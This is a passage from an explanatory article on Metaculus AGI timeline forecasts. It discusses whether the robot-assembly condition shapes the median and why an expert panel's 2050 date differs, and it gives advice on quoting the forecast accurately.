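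Forecasters' reactions to news could provide a stronger test. A forecaster who took the conditions literally would move her date a lot when a robot assembled something complicated from a manual, and only slightly when a chatbot set another exam record. A forecaster with a general idea of AGI might do the opposite. Metaculus keeps the history of its medians, so a researcher could compare the median before and after each of the main robot demonstrations and language-model releases.

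Random movement in the median makes it hard to measure the effect of events such as robot demonstrations. In early 2026 the median moved by seven months in 17 days for no obvious reason. If random changes over a few weeks are typically about six months, and a good robot demonstration moves the median by three months, a researcher would need about 16 such demonstrations to see the average effect clearly. There have been far fewer than that.

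Comments might reveal people's reasons more directly. A researcher could count how many mention the robot and check whether those commenters gave later dates. But the question had 650 comments in March 2026 and 670 in late October, so at most about 20 of the remaining comments were posted during the months when the median fell by nearly two years.

Nobody seems to have published either analysis. The broad movements of the median are easier to see, but they fit both explanations. Since 2023 the median has changed direction at about the same times as the well-known forecasters' dates in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), although most of those forecasters were predicting AI that does intellectual work. You'd expect this if Metaculus users were following the general mood. But better language models can also read manuals and plan a robot's actions, so someone who read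 the criteria carefully might have changed their forecast in the same directions.

The year to October 2026 is just as ambiguous. The general AI question's median moved two and a half years earlier, while the weak AI question's barely changed. Perhaps forecasters had noticed progress with robots, which matters only to the general AI question. But the weak AI question's date was already less than two years away in October 2025, so it had little room to move earlier.

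An experiment would show much faster whether the robot condition influences the forecast. Metaculus could show the full criteria to one randomly chosen group of forecasters, the same text without the robot condition to another, and only the title to a third. If all three groups gave similar dates, the condition would evidently have little influence.

Until someone tries this, the best guess is that the crowd is mixed. Some forecasters have clearly studied the conditions, since they argue about them in detail, and others are probably reporting a feeling about AGI. The published median doesn't show how many of each there are.

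### Why a panel without robots said 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median of 2050 for a definition that requires no physical work. If robotics is the main obstacle, dropping the physical requirement should produce an earlier date, so the panel's date, two decades later than Metaculus's, needs an explanation.

The two dates aren't quite comparable. The panel's date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The Metaculus forecast has no such condition, so it also covers the possibility that AGI never arrives.

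Multiplying the panel's probabilities by 0.8 removes the condition. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts gave a conditional chance of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it would reach 62.5% in about 2057. This is approximate, since it combines the medians of two separate answers, but it makes the gap between the panel and Metaculus about 27 years. The same method puts the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2039 at 20%. Metaculus users gave their own list a 75% chance by October 2036.

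Most of the explanation is probably in the definition:

| | General AI question | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Four tests that at least some humans can pass | Better than the 90th-percentile professional |
| Range of work | One conversation, one kit and two exams | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Availability | One demonstration, or a credible statement | On sale |
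| Cost | No limit | At most five times the cost of human labour |
| Who decides | Metaculus administrators or a committee | More than half of the panel |
| Date that counts | First public report, even if the decision comes later | When a majority agrees |

That definition requires AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Suppose there are 200 such occupations, and that by some year AI has a 99% chance of doing so in each. If the chances were independent, the chance that it did so in all 200 would be only 13%. In reality they would be closely linked, which makes the true figure much higher, but a single occupation could still delay the date. It could easily be one in which people disagree about what good work is, such as diplomacy or psychotherapy.

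The final row also affects the date. If a qualifying system goes on sale in 2040 and it takes four years to convince most of the panel, the panel's answer is 2044, but a slow decision wouldn't change the date on Metaculus.

The panel's other answers support this explanation. The same survey asked when an AI model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. So people who put AGI in mid-century gave dates close to those on Metaculus when asked about short, measurable tasks, and they evidently expect most of the difficulty to come after AI can do such tasks.

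Some of the gap could still be due to who was forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, groups forecasting similar lists differed widely. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same definition in different ways can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

The panel may also be too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares various groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd counts himself among those who underestimated it.

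The panel was wrong about 18 months of progress, which makes it a poor reason to dismiss the Metaculus date. The panel could still be right about 2050, because the remaining problems may be of a different kind. It is better evidence that passing four tests and outperforming nearly all professionals could be many years apart.

### How to quote the date

TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) misuses the date. It cites a Metaculus forecast as evidence that the median expert estimate for AGI has collapsed to 2033, but doesn't name the question or mention the robot. "Expert" is also wrong, because anyone can forecast on Metaculus. The article repeats the doubtful claim that the median was 50 years away in 2020. By October 2026, its 2033 figure was more than two years out of date.

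The Decoder was more careful in 2023, explaining in its article that there were two questions and that the January 2026 date was for weak AI. But the headline was about "human-like AI by 2026", and many people read only the headline.

A few habits prevent most of these mistakes:

- Name the question. "Metaculus predicts AGI" could refer to either of the two main questions or to Barnett's newer one.
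- Mention the robot, because most readers will assume that the question is about a chatbot.
- Give the day of the reading. The median can move by half a year within a few weeks.
- Give the middle half along with the median, so that readers can see how uncertain the forecasters are.
- Call them forecasters or Metaculus users, and describe the event as a public announcement.
- Don't present the date as a forecast of job automation or superintelligence.

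Using the date to predict job automation requires particular care. Metaculus has a separate question about the share of Americans who will have jobs five years after AGI. In October 2026 its median was 39.7%, whereas a little under 60% of Americans have had jobs in recent years. But the forecast gave a one-in-four chance that the share would be above 55.6%, only a modest change. Just 28 people had answered, and about six of them would carry half the weight, so the numbers are weak evidence. They do show that even people who accept that AGI will arrive disagree widely about what it would do to employment.

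AI researchers also give very different dates for ability and automation. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

None of the general AI question's four conditions requires a system to be better than the best humans at anything. Metaculus also has a separate question for superintelligence, about how long after weak AI it will arrive.

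A planner can still use the date, preferably as one of several scenarios. Sarma and colleagues advise against optimising for a single year. A government department that reads "2030" and schedules its preparations for 2029 ignores the one-in-four chance of an announcement before 26 March 2028. It would do better to have a rough plan for that case and another for a system that hasn't arrived by late 2036, and to decide in advance what evidence would make it switch plans.

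A one-sentence summary could read: "On 26 October 2026, Metaculus users gave even odds that by November 2030 somebody would announce an AI system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, two exams and a robot assembly task, and the middle half of their forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036."
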